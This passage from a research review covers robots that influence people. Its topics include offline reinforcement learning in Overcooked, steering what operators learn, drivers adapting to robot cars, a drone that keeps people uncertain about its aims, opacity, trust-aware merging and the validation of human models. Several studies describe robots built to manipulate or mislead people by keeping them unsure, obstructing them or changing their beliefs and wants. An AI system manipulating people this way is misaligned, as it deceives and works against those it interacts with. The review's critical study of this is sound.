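r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that followed and a′ is the action the robot would take there. Suppose that a plate next to the partner leads on average to 8 points, and γ is 0.9. Putting the plate down then has a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, even if nothing came of it in the recording where someone did so. If carrying the plate to the pot is worth only 5, the robot puts it down. This is called stitching. It works only if the recordings pass through the same state, or states similar enough for the network to treat them alike.

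The network may greatly overestimate the value of an action that nobody in the recordings took, and it can't correct the estimate by trying the action. Hong and colleagues therefore use conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for such actions.

The researchers tested the method in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They had 20 recordings of pairs playing normally and five in which one player, without the other knowing, also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. They then changed the scoring so that soup counted double in one kitchen if the human player delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. They rescored the recordings under the new rules and used them to train a computer-controlled player.

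Ten people played with each version. The player trained by offline reinforcement learning scored higher than players that imitated all the recordings or only the best ones, and higher than one trained in a simulator with artificial partners. In one game, it put a plate near the person and went to fetch more ingredients. The person dropped an onion and served the soup. The researchers checked that this behaviour as a whole appeared nowhere in the recordings, although parts of it did. The five special recordings probably made items left on counters more common than in ordinary play.

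In a second experiment, the computer-controlled player also estimated a strategy vector and updated it during the game. It blocked the person's way when they headed for the onions and returned to its own work once they went for tomatoes. It scored higher than a version of LILI adapted to recordings. To test whether the gain came from influencing people, Hong and colleagues also paired each method with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the methods then did about equally well, so the advantage depended on having a partner who could change.

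Scores also rose sharply between the first and last 100 steps of a game, which the researchers take as further evidence of influence. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can deliver anything until the first soup has cooked. In this second experiment, the recordings did contain attempts at influence, because the researchers had told one player in each pair about the tomato bonus and the other only that they were missing some information.

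In both experiments, the new scoring made people's usual way of playing inefficient. A partner that could talk might have told them about the bonus. Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence a "double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong objective would make people perform worse.

### Steering what a person learns

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, start from what the person believes. Someone who operates a robot arm by remote control for the first time may expect it to stop as soon as they let go of the joystick. When it keeps moving, they revise their idea of how heavy or sluggish it is. The researchers represent this idea as a set of numbers θ, such as the arm's physical properties, and learning as a rule for how θ changes:

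θ_{t+1} = f(θ_0, everything the person has seen and done so far)

They fit f to recordings of people learning a task, without assuming that people learn in any particular way, such as by Bayes' rule. They do assume that people choose roughly the best action given their current beliefs. Finding that action would generally mean solving a new planning problem every time a belief changes, so they approximate the arm's movement with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic function, for which the best action has a known formula. The robot then includes θ in the state it plans over, so it can choose actions for their effect on what the person learns.

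Suppose the arm coasts for 10 centimetres and the person expects it not to coast. They correct 20% of their remaining error after each slow movement and 50% after each fast one, which shows the coasting more clearly. Three slow movements bring their estimate to 4.9 centimetres, and three fast ones bring it to 8.8. A robot designed only to finish the current job might use slow movements, but one designed to have a skilled operator later would use fast ones.

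In a study with a real seven-joint arm, Tian and colleagues found that the method could help people become better operators. They still describe influencing how people learn as an open problem. Their model assumes that the person doesn't take the robot's actions into account, and so isn't aware of how it is guiding them. Someone who realised that the arm was moving oddly to teach them might draw different conclusions from its movements.

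The robot changes the person's beliefs in whatever way increases its reward, so it makes them more accurate only if its reward function favours that. The numbers θ can also represent a person's goals or preferences, in which case the same planner would change what the person wants.

### Language models as simulated people

Most of the robots in these experiments practised with partners that followed rules written by researchers. A large language model could be a more varied partner, because it can react plausibly to situations that no rule covers. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, use one to simulate a person living with a household robot. The robot receives no instructions, so it has to work out from past behaviour what the person is likely to need and do it before they ask.

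Researchers usually test such robots against recordings or fixed models of people, which don't react to the robot. Suppose a recording shows someone making coffee with cream and sugar every morning. A robot that gets out the cream matches the recording and scores well. It scores just as well if it gets in the person's way, or if the person wants tea that day and has to put the cream back. In Patel and Chernova's test, a language model changes the simulated person's behaviour in response to the robot. The score compares what the person achieves, and how much effort it takes, with what would have happened without the robot.

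In this test, the best earlier methods did far worse than in earlier tests, and some made more work for the person than they saved. Patel and Chernova's method, which first infers the person's goals and then plans around them, did much better. Testing a robot with a person who doesn't respond to it can therefore be very misleading. This test doesn't establish how real households would respond, and a language model may well be more patient or more consistent than a real person when the robot puts something in the wrong place.

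Patel and Chernova use the simulated person to evaluate robots meant to help, and don't train a robot to influence anyone. But their simulator could replace the hand-written partners that RILI trains with. A robot trained that way would learn to influence the language model, and might learn tricks that work only on it, much as LILI's off-centre blocks worked only against a precise striker.

### What the strategy vector means

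Even with better training partners, a designer using LILI or its successors couldn't tell from the strategy vector what the robot is changing in a person, because the vector has no agreed meaning.

This follows from how the encoder and decoder learn. They are trained only to make the decoder's predictions accurate, and scrambling the vector's eight numbers in a way the decoder could undo would leave those predictions just as good. So no single number has to represent trust, caution or anything else, and two robots trained on the same encounters may end up with quite different vectors. The distance between two vectors is equally arbitrary. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they measured stability by distance, and better ones when they sorted the vectors into a few groups and checked only whether the group had changed.

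The vector may also leave out distinctions that matter a lot to the person. Suppose one driver slows down behind a robot car because they trust it, and another because it frightens them. If both leave the same gap and brake at the same moments, the robot's records of them are identical, and so are their vectors. A robot that benefits when drivers slow down gains nothing by earning their trust instead of frightening them. A designer who wanted to forbid frightening people couldn't use the vector to define that rule.

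Designers can still measure effects on behaviour, as Parekh and Losey did when they counted how often people hid in the upper half of the circle. But designers will find only the effects they think to look for. They also can't tell from these measurements whether people have changed their minds about the robot, formed a habit or come to want something different.

When a model uses explicit quantities, such as Chen and colleagues' trust score or Tian and colleagues' θ, a designer can at least say what the robot is supposed to change, and can compare it with a questionnaire or with the arm's true physical properties. But the robot can then represent only what the designer thought of, and Tian and colleagues had to simplify even that to make the calculation possible. If people slow down for a reason that isn't in the model, the robot will attribute the slowdown to one of the reasons the model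 includes.

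## How people adapt to a robot that influences them

A driver who has braked for the same merging car ten times may refuse to brake the eleventh time. Neither the leader-follower planners nor LILI and its successors can predict this, because their models leave out how people's reactions change as they get used to being influenced.

### Influence fades with experience

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues tested how long a leader-follower car keeps its influence. Their study had 45 online participants and 10 who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the robot car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of how each encounter began and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. All participants earned points for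 moving forward along the road and lost points for crashing. The slower the person drove, the more points the robot car scored.

The online participants passed the robot car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, and the drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road (p < 0.001 for both). People had learned to anticipate the car and either ignored it or found a way around it.

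The roundabout was a partial exception. Online participants rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so their choices hardly changed (p = 0.248). Drivers in the simulator did make more progress at the roundabout by the end, as in the other two settings.

The evidence that influence fades is fairly good, since the change appears in both groups and, among the ten drivers, in each setting separately. Sagheb and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which robots quickly lost their influence over people in a simple repeated driving scenario. How much of the change was a response to being influenced is less clear. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert-level scores, so they had already learned the controls, but they may have been getting better at driving near any other car. A comparison group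 that met a car not programmed to slow them down would have shown how much of the change came from that extra practice.

The scoring also gave people a strong reason to resist, because the robot car gained exactly when they lost speed. People have no such reason to resist a robot arm that hands them a mug so that they grip it without straining their wrist. So the experiment doesn't show that influence also fades when it helps the person.

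### Modelling people whose rules change

Sagheb and colleagues built their 2025 framework to predict this kind of adaptation. It describes a person with two hidden variables. The strategy z determines what the person does now, for example whether they drive aggressively or defensively. The rules φ determine how the strategy changes in response to the robot. Write s for the positions and speeds of both parties, a_R and a_H for the robot's and the person's actions, and a prime for the value at the next step:

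a_H = π_H(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

A driver's rules may at first amount to "become defensive when the robot car merges". After many merges, g_l may change them to "become aggressive when the robot car merges".

The robot can observe s but not z or φ, so the problem is a **mixed-observability Markov decision process** (MOMDP), which is closely related to the POMDP. The robot seeks the policy that maximizes expected total reward over all the encounters, accounting for how its present actions affect the person's future rules.

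One of the paper's simulated drivers starts out as a follower. If the robot car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts to plan as a leader and expects the robot car to respond. After a crash, the driver goes back to following. Suppose that a merge in front of a follower is worth one point, a merge in front of a leader is worth nothing, and the cars never crash. A robot car that merges every time earns four points and then nothing. One that merges every other time never triggers the change, and earns 50 points over 100 encounters. A planner without φ can't find this strategy, because in its model merging now never makes later merges harder.

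Over 100 simulated encounters, the robot car with the full model slowed drivers down more than the leader-follower car did and had fewer collisions. The test favoured the full model, because the two values of φ it considered were the same two roles that the simulated driver switched between. In three further simulations, a robot with the full model also influenced people more often than one using a method from the LILI family, which had to relearn the person's strategy whenever the rules changed.

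Sagheb and colleagues show that both older kinds of planner solve simplified versions of this problem. The leader-follower planner treats z as the robot's own plan, assumes that the person can see it, and leaves out φ. Since the robot knows its own plan, nothing is hidden, and it only has to find the best plan given the person's best response. LILI and its successors keep z hidden but hold φ constant, and assume that the robot will learn all the hidden values at the next step. Under this assumption, called the QMDP approximation, the robot has no reason to probe for these values, because it expects to learn them anyway. It can make its best guess about the person and plan as if the guess were correct.

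This is a useful way to compare the methods, but it gives little evidence about whether the framework describes people well. In principle, φ could store everything that has happened so far, and then almost any way of adapting would fit the equations. The difficult part is choosing φ and g_l for real people. Because g_l is itself a fixed function, this planner would fail with a driver who adapts in a way that g_l doesn't cover, just as the older planners failed with drivers whose rules changed.

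### Keeping people uncertain

Solving the full problem takes too long for many robots, so Sagheb and colleagues also derive a one-step version. It assumes that the robot will discover the hidden values two steps from now instead of one, so the robot has to plan for only one change in belief. In this version, z is the person's reward function and φ is the person's belief about what the robot is trying to achieve. The robot maximises

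total task reward + λ × H(φ′)

where H(φ′) is the entropy of the person's belief at the next step and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. The probing car described earlier earned reward for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. This robot earns reward for increasing the person's uncertainty about the robot.

The full problem has no such bonus. A planner that solved it exactly would keep people uncertain only when that increased its task reward, while the one-step version rewards keeping them uncertain whether or not it helps.

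In the 2022 paper that introduced the bonus, the person is unsure whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions. Suppose someone keeps crossing paths with a drone and thinks it 80% likely that the drone cares. A drone that cares backs off early 90% of the time, and one that doesn't backs off early 30% of the time. If the drone backs off early, the person's belief rises to 92% and their uncertainty falls to 0.39 bits. If the drone holds its course, their belief drops to 36% and their uncertainty rises to 0.95 bits. Holding course leaves the person about 0.55 bits more uncertain than backing off would. If holding course also reduces the drone's task reward by 1 point, the drone will still do it whenever λ is above about 1.8.

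At the next encounter the person starts from 36%, and the same calculation now favors backing off, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty, while holding course leaves 0.39. So the drone backs off. It keeps mixing the two actions, and the person never learns what to expect. The drone does avoid collisions, so the method works by keeping the person thinking that it might not. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such robots may "mislead" people. Soni and Fox tested a related idea on pedestrians, using a vehicle that always kept a small chance of not yielding.

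In the 2022 paper, the researchers also tried two simpler ways to make the robot unpredictable, adding random noise to its movements and rewarding it for taking paths it had not taken before. They compared all of these methods in simulation by testing them on five kinds of driver, two of which imitated the recorded drivers from the first study. The car that kept drivers uncertain about its aims slowed every kind of driver more than the ordinary leader-follower car or the noisy one did.

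### Tests with a drone and a driving simulator

Eleven people then took part in an experiment with a real drone. They walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, while the drone flew across their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a leader-follower drone and 25 with the one-step version. The leader-follower drone always backed off once the person came within a fixed distance, while the one-step drone sometimes backed off earlier and sometimes later.

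The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time reversing (p < 0.001), which the researchers interpret as less influence over people. But reversing time also depends on the drone's rule for backing off. A drone that waits until someone is very close will reverse less in that encounter, even if the person walks the same way. The experiment also provides only weak evidence that the leader-follower drone's influence faded. It reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported p of 0.09 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18.

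The 2025 paper presents this experiment and the 36-encounter driving study again, so the repeated results aren't separate confirmation. Its new experiment with people is a larger driving study, in which Sagheb and colleagues had 20 people drive in a simulator alongside three versions of the robot car: a leader-follower car, the same car with random noise added to its actions, and a car that used a near-exact solution of the full problem. Each person met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, or 180 encounters per person.

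In both settings, drivers made less progress with the third car than with either of the others (p < 0.001). At the intersection, they also had fewer collisions with it. On the highway, it collided about as often as the noisy car (p = 0.87), and the researchers suggest that drivers weaved between lanes to get past whichever car they met.

After driving with each version, people rated the third car as harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) or the noisy car (p < 0.001), and felt they had changed their own driving more in response to it. The noisy car was meant to be unpredictable too, but small random movements change a car's exact path and hardly affect whether it will block another driver, which presumably matters more to someone who wants to get past.

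The p-values make these results look more certain than they are. The tests of progress and collisions treat the 600 encounters with each car in each setting as independent, but they came from only 20 people, and encounters with the same driver tend to be alike. The drone study has the same problem, with 328 pairs of measurements from 11 people. The researchers tested the ratings across the 20 drivers, which avoids this problem. The driving tests also compare averages over all the encounters, so they don't show whether influence lasted to the end. For that claim, the paper relies on plots and example paths, and it does not report a test of whether the three cars lost influence at different rates.

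The 20 drivers were mostly young men (16 were men) from one university. Sixteen had played racing games, and the group may have been quicker than most people to look for ways around an opponent. "Long-term" here means a few dozen encounters in a laboratory, where a collision only lowered a score.

The robot car's aim also limits the results. The car is supposed to keep drivers at a safe speed, but its score keeps rising as the driver slows down, even to a standstill. A collision takes only 10 points from the robot car but 100 from the driver, so the driver has more reason to give way. The experiments show that a robot can keep obstructing people who are trying to get past it. A car designed only to reach its exit would gain less from obstructing anyone, and drivers would have less reason to resist it.

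### Predictable and legible robots

Much other research aims to make robots easier to understand. In 2013, Dragan and two colleagues distinguished two ways a movement can be easy to understand, and later work has kept their terms. A movement is **predictable** if it is what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is **legible** if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement.

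Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line, but for the first half of it an observer can't tell which cup the arm is heading for. A legible arm swings out to the right at once, which makes the goal obvious but the path longer and stranger than the observer would have expected. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that exaggerating a movement can make it more legible but less predictable. A robot can also make its goal clear but move unpredictably because it replans abruptly or jitters on the way.

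*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which legible movement made people feel safer and more comfortable and increased their trust. Legible movement can also save people work. The robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) shares control with a user, infers which goal the user is steering towards, and exaggerates its movement towards that goal to show what it has inferred. Users who could see that the robot was right let it take over earlier, which reduced their effort by 27% in a study with a physical robot and by 47% in a simulated one. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compared hallway robots that signalled their destination with robots that signalled on which side they would pass, and found that the effects depended on which of these the robot signalled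 and on whether the person was distracted.

The studies of lasting influence seem to recommend the opposite, but only about whether people should know if the robot will give way. In the drone experiment, people knew where the drone was going because it flew between the same places every time, but they were unsure whether it would give way. A robot car could likewise signal clearly that it wants to merge without revealing what it will do if the other driver refuses. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that a robot whose movements can't resolve an ambiguity should explicitly yield or ask for clarification. A robot that followed this advice would give up the uncertainty that the one-step drone depends on.

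### When hiding information helps both sides

People and robots sometimes do better together when the robot hides something, even if both want the same result. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, call a robot opaque if a person ends up with the same belief about it whatever it is like. They study robots that may be capable or limited, where only the robot knows which it is.

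In the simplest example, a person and a robot move together along a line. A block at position 0 is worth 1 point and a block at position 2 is worth 2 points. They start at 0.6 and have five steps. At each step the person can move them by 0.2 and the robot by 0.1. A limited robot can only move left. They can reach the far block only if the robot is capable and both move right in all five steps. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable, so heading for the far block is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, compared with 1 point for the near block. The person learns too slowly for one or two moves by the robot to change which block they head for. A capable robot therefore does best by helping with the near block, which makes it look like a limited one.

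In the paper's simulations, opaque behaviour was more often the best choice when encounters were short or people learned slowly. With more time or faster learners, transparency was better for cooperative robots, because the person could use what the robot had revealed. In the competitive driving experiments, however, concealment was better when encounters were repeated, because people used what they had learned to get around the robot.

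The researchers tested short encounters with 43 people. Thirty of them shared control of a simulated car online, and 13 built towers of blocks with a robot arm. Both groups scored higher with opaque robots, and neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot. In the tower task, people identified the opaque arm's type correctly 48% of the time, no better than guessing, and the transparent arm's type 75% of the time. The opaque arm picked the same blocks whatever its type, and the researchers think this consistency made it easier to coordinate with. Better coordination raised scores, since each pair of matching blocks earned half a point and each mismatch lost half a point.

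A robot can conceal its abilities and still be easy to predict. The opaque arm did this, and its consistent behavior helped people. The drone kept its influence by behaving inconsistently, so a designer who wants people to trust a robot might accept the arm's kind of concealment but not the drone's.

### Influence without erratic behaviour

Several of the same researchers have since criticised the reliance on unpredictability. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, report that it narrows safety margins and makes people trust the robot less and feel less comfortable. They also object that solving the full problem takes too much computation and that the leader-follower assumption behind the 2022 method is unrealistic.

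Their controller keeps the two hidden variables but gives them simpler meanings. Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how the driver sees the robot car, from assertive (0) to defensive (1), and it changes slowly over many encounters. The strategy z changes quickly and represents how much weight the driver gives to progress and to safety at the moment. Drivers who see the car as defensive tend to favour progress and refuse to let it in. The robot car estimates φ partly from how the driver behaves and partly from its own recent manoeuvres, since a car that has just merged aggressively has probably made the driver think that it won't yield. When the two cars are close enough to compete for space, the planner adds this cost to the cost of the task:

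β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The total penalises the car for erratic behaviour and for being seen as easy to exploit. The weight β sets the balance between trust and influence, from trust alone at 0 to influence alone at 1. A separate constraint requires the car to keep doing its immediate task well.

In a study of repeated lane merges with human participants, Mun and colleagues report that this car performed about as well as cars that relied on unpredictability, and that people trusted it significantly more. In a demonstration with real vehicles, the car merged in ten successive encounters, and the human driver kept yielding.

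This suggests that a car could also keep its influence through a reputation for going ahead. A driver who has learned that the car reliably does so has good reason to yield, without having to be confused. But drivers will test that reputation, and a car that must always avoid a collision can't always go ahead. Ten encounters may be too few for a driver to find this out. Mun and colleagues also cite work by Peng and colleagues that calculates how much trust a robot needs before it can influence people openly, though the calculation assumes that people don't change. The *Publications* page of the Virginia Tech laboratory involved in this research lists no journal or conference for either the 2025 framework or BAIT, so perhaps neither has passed peer review yet.

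Studies of longer relationships with robots are mostly about trust and companionship. The 2025 review *Long-term interactions with social robots* found few studies set in workplaces, where people and robots would share space every day. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) found that a robot's social behaviour affects how trust develops over repeated meetings, and that different kinds of trust are worth measuring separately. *Trust-aware planning* models trust over repeated encounters in which the person and the robot understand the task differently, so the robot may have to act less efficiently to match what the person expects. Pandya, a co-author of the 2025 framework, covers influence in single encounters in the thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) and leaves repeated ones to future work.

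On real roads, people would also adapt to whole fleets of robot cars. A driver may never meet the same robot car twice but could meet hundreds that run the same software, and could hear from other drivers that these cars always back off. The 2025 framework covers one robot and one person. Each additional person adds another z and φ to the hidden state, and Sagheb and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which simplifications would make the larger problem solvable.

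## Testing the human model and staying safe when it is wrong

In the nudging example, the robot car's planner predicts that the driver will brake by 0.64. The nudge is worthwhile only if the driver brakes by at least half that amount, 0.32. If the driver brakes by only 0.16, the car scores −0.32. Designers can reduce this risk by testing the human model before a robot relies on it. They can also restrict what the robot may do, so that a wrong prediction delays the robot instead of causing a collision.

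### Testing a driver model on real traffic

Researchers usually use a simulator to demonstrate planners that count on people's reactions. The other driver is either software or a volunteer who sees the road from above. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argue that neither test shows how a planner would do in traffic, because the software may never have been compared with real drivers and the volunteers feel neither motion nor danger. Testing an unproven planner on a road could hurt someone, so they propose first testing the driver model on recordings of ordinary traffic, preferably filmed from drones, because people who know about a camera may drive differently.

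Their test has two stages. The tactical stage checks whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the real driver, such as changing lanes or staying behind the car in front. The operational stage checks only acceptable manoeuvres, to see whether the model carries them out as people do, for example with similar gaps. A single average error could be small even when the model makes a serious mistake. For example, if the model predicts that a driver will sideswipe a car in the next lane, the predicted path may be only a metre or so from the real one.

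Siebinga and colleagues applied the test to a close copy of the Berkeley driver model. They used drone recordings of German motorways, which contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward function has no such rule. For each lane change, they estimated the reward function's weights from that driver's path, put the model in the same starting position and let it drive. They also gave the model the exact future paths of all the surrounding cars, which made the test easier than real prediction.

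The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In nearly all of these, the procedure was moving towards weights that would have rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. In the other 3,279 cases, the model changed lanes as the real driver had 40.2% of the time. It hit another vehicle in 26.7% of cases, left the road in 15.0% and stayed behind the car in front in 18.1%. If the failed fits count as wrong predictions, the model chose the right manoeuvre for only 24% of the recorded lane changes. When it did change lanes, it crossed the line an average of 0.85 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for the real drivers, and was closing on that car much faster.

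Many of the collisions happen because the model's collision penalty covers a fixed area around each car. Someone who moves into a busy left lane often enters that area, and the fitting procedure can match this behavior only by making the penalty small. The small penalty does little to steer the model away from the slower car ahead, while moving left still lowers its score, so it stays in its lane and drives into the car in front. Siebinga and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on the time left before a collision instead of distance, because earlier research has linked that time to how people judge risk.

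The 40% figure may be unfair to the original model. The copy kept the original's five planning steps, but each step lasted only one frame of the recordings, which have 25 frames per second, so it planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. Hardly any lane change benefits the driver that quickly. The test also covers lane changes that drivers chose to make, whereas the Berkeley planner mainly has to predict how a driver reacts to another car's lane change. Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a planner, so their results don't show how often a robot car using it would crash. But the model's earlier success in a simulator evidently doesn't carry over to natural traffic without further work.

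Even a well-fitted model can be dangerous if the planner uses only its most likely prediction. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) make this criticism of the Berkeley planner in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*. They studied two cars that have to swap lanes within a short stretch of highway, where either driver may speed up to go first or brake to go second. They recorded 1,105 such encounters between pairs of people in a driving simulator and trained a neural network to produce many possible human responses to each candidate plan. Their robot car simulates nearly 100,000 of these responses every 0.3 seconds and chooses the plan that scores best on average, so even a response with a 10% chance affects the decision.

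### Reactions and coincidences

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues trained a network on a far larger collection of recordings, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. Most of them worked at the robotaxi company Waymo. Their method, **conditional behaviour prediction**, predicts what one car will do if another car takes a particular action. During training, the network usually receives one car's real future path as an extra input and learns to predict the paths of the cars around it. This extra input reduced the average error by about 10%.

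The network may still treat a correlation as a cause, so the improvement doesn't show that it has learned how drivers react. Suppose half of all drivers slow down near a merging car, but not because of it. The merging car goes ahead 90% of the time when the driver beside it has slowed down and 5% of the time otherwise, so the driver had slowed down in about 95% of the completed merges in the recordings. If a planner used 95% as the probability that a driver will brake, it would merge, because its expected score would appear to be about 4.2 with the rewards used earlier (10 points for a merge and −100 for a collision). But if the robot car merges regardless of what the driver is doing, only 50% of drivers will slow down, and its expected score is −45.

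Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show the same error in a simulation of two cars whose paths cross. Both are 15 metres from the crossing point. The human's car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot car evaluates a plan to accelerate hard and get there first. According to the conditional prediction, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated what would actually happen, the human sometimes didn't yield, and braked much later than predicted when they did.

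The conditional prediction treats the robot car's whole path as something that has already been observed. In effect, it describes a driver who knew about the plan from the start. A real driver sees the robot car's movements only as they happen. Tang and colleagues therefore want networks to predict what drivers would do if the robot car were made to follow the path whatever the others did, which statisticians call an intervention. They write the two quantities as

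P(human path | robot path)  and  P(human path | do(robot path))

Networks are usually compared by their error on recorded driving, but the recorded drivers were all responding to one another, so a network that wrongly exploits hints from the future will always have the lower error. Tang and colleagues add a check for this. A driver's movements in the first moments can't depend on what the robot car does later, so a network shouldn't use the later part of the robot car's path to predict them. To test whether it does, they divide the path into segments and measure how much each segment improves the prediction of those first moments, averaged over all combinations of the other segments. For an interventional prediction, this average, called a Shapley value, should be close to zero for every segment except the first. They found that Trajectron++, a leading prediction network, failed the check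 when trained on a public collection of driving data.

A network can also pass the check by design. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) divides the forecast into stages and lets each stage depend only on the robot car's movements up to that point. The network by Distelzweig and colleagues, which predicts one short step at a time, should have the same property. But a network that gets the order of events right can still mistake a coincidence for a reaction. Tolstaya and colleagues give the example of two cars in neighbouring lanes that slow down because a traffic light has changed. Their network can't distinguish this from one driver reacting to the other. A step-by-step network would have the same trouble if its input didn't include the light, or if one driver had waved the other car in.

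A network may also score well without using information about interactions. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) used Shapley values to measure which inputs path-predicting networks rely on. On popular data sets, the networks made no real use of the features that describe other people or cars, although their designers had claimed that they did. The networks did use these features on basketball data, where players constantly respond to each other. Average accuracy on ordinary recordings is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can predict reactions, because most of the time there is nothing to react to.

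### Measuring how much one party affects another

Tolstaya and colleagues also use their network to measure influence. They compare the forecast for driver B when A's plan is known with the forecast when it isn't. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(a) = Σ P(b | a) log [P(b | a) / P(b)]

where a is A's plan and the sum runs over everything B might do. Suppose A merges 25% of the time. B brakes 80% of the time if A merges and 10% of the time if A stays in lane, so B brakes 27.5% of the time overall. Merging has a divergence of 0.86 bits and staying in lane 0.13 bits. The average over A's possible plans is 0.32 bits, which is called the mutual information between the two drivers' paths.

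This average helps a robot car decide which of the surrounding vehicles deserve attention. Tolstaya and colleagues predicted a self-driving car's path using only some of the vehicles in a scene. When they kept just a few, choosing those with the highest mutual information gave better predictions than choosing the nearest. With more than four vehicles, choosing the nearest worked better. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which driver is affecting the other. It is also high for two cars that brake for the same traffic light, even if neither affects the other.

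Transfer entropy has a direction. It measures how much better one can predict the person's next movement by knowing what the robot has recently done, in addition to what the person has done:

T = H(person's next movement | person's past) − H(person's next movement | person's past, robot's past)

In *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to study how close people stand to a robot during a conversation. An operator spoke to six participants through a wheeled robot with a tablet, and occasionally drove it forwards or backwards or turned it on the spot. Turning made little difference. When the robot came closer, people usually stepped back after it had stopped, but when it backed away, they started to follow at once.

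The results are plausible, but they come from about 15 minutes of data. The camera was on the robot, so the measured distance changed whenever the robot moved, even if the person stood still. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving both predictions the robot's last half-second of movement. The operator could also see the participants and may have responded to them, so some of the robot's apparent influence on the participants could have been their influence on the robot. The researchers list better causal modelling among the next steps and suggest that a robot could use such a measure to choose its actions.

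None of these quantities includes the robot's reward, which the definition by Sagheb and colleagues requires. For example, a robot that startles someone has a large effect on them but may gain nothing from it.

### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

A robot can also check its human model while using it. In the nudging example, suppose one kind of driver brakes by 0.8 times the nudge and another by 0.2 times. If the robot car assigns probability p to having met the first kind, its best nudge is 0.2 + 0.6p. That is 0.8 if the driver is certain to be the first kind, 0.5 if both kinds are equally likely, and 0.2 if the driver is certain to be the second. Each weak reaction lowers p and makes the next nudge smaller.

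Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, cite several planners that adjust their predictions in this way, including one that Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2018. Planners of this type often start from the same probability formula as the Berkeley driver model and multiply the person's reward by a confidence level c:

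P(action) is proportional to exp(c × reward of the action)

When c is high, nearly all the probability goes to the actions that the model scores highest. When c is 0, every action is equally likely, and the robot has to keep clear of everywhere the person could soon be. The robot updates its belief about c with Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the model is good, and that a good model is wrong about the next step 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. After one wrong prediction the robot is 69% sure, and after two it is 36% sure.

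This works well for a driver who used to yield to the robot car but stopped after getting used to it, because the car will detect the change without a model of its cause. But the safety guarantee depends on the probabilities being accurate. If people do things that no value of c would make likely, the real risk of a collision can be much higher than the calculated one. The robot also becomes careful only after it has made a wrong prediction, and during a tight merge the first wrong prediction may be the one that causes a collision.

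### Preparing for the worst reaction

A robot does not need probabilities if it plans for the person's worst possible reaction. In the nudging example, the worst reaction is not to brake at all, so a robot car that allows for every reaction stays in its lane. If its designers can rule out braking by less than 0.2 times the nudge, the best choice is to nudge by 0.2, which guarantees a score of at least 0.04. With a responsive driver, this small nudge scores 0.28, less than half the 0.64 that the full nudge would score.

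For movements that take time, the standard method is a **reach-avoid game**. The robot tries to reach a target without a collision, and an imaginary opponent moves the person's body so as to prevent this. The solution is a value for every state x:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over robot actions of max over human actions of V(next state) } }

The function g is positive if the robot and the person are colliding, and l is zero or negative if the robot has reached its target. A collision makes V positive whatever happens next. If there is no collision and the robot is at its target, it has succeeded. Otherwise, success depends on the next state, given the robot's best action and the opponent's most harmful reply. If V is zero or negative, the robot can reach the target safely whatever the opponent does.

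The guarantee is as strong as any in this field, but it depends on which movements the designers assume the person can make. Suppose a person's hand is 60 centimetres from a mug, and a robot arm needs one second to take the mug and withdraw. If the designers assume the hand can move at up to 1 metre per second, it could reach the mug in 0.6 seconds, so the arm has to wait. If they assume a limit of 0.4 metres per second, the hand would need at least 1.5 seconds, so the arm can go ahead. Setting the limit too high makes the robot wait when it doesn't need to, but the guarantee no longer holds if a person moves faster than the limit.

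### People who don't react

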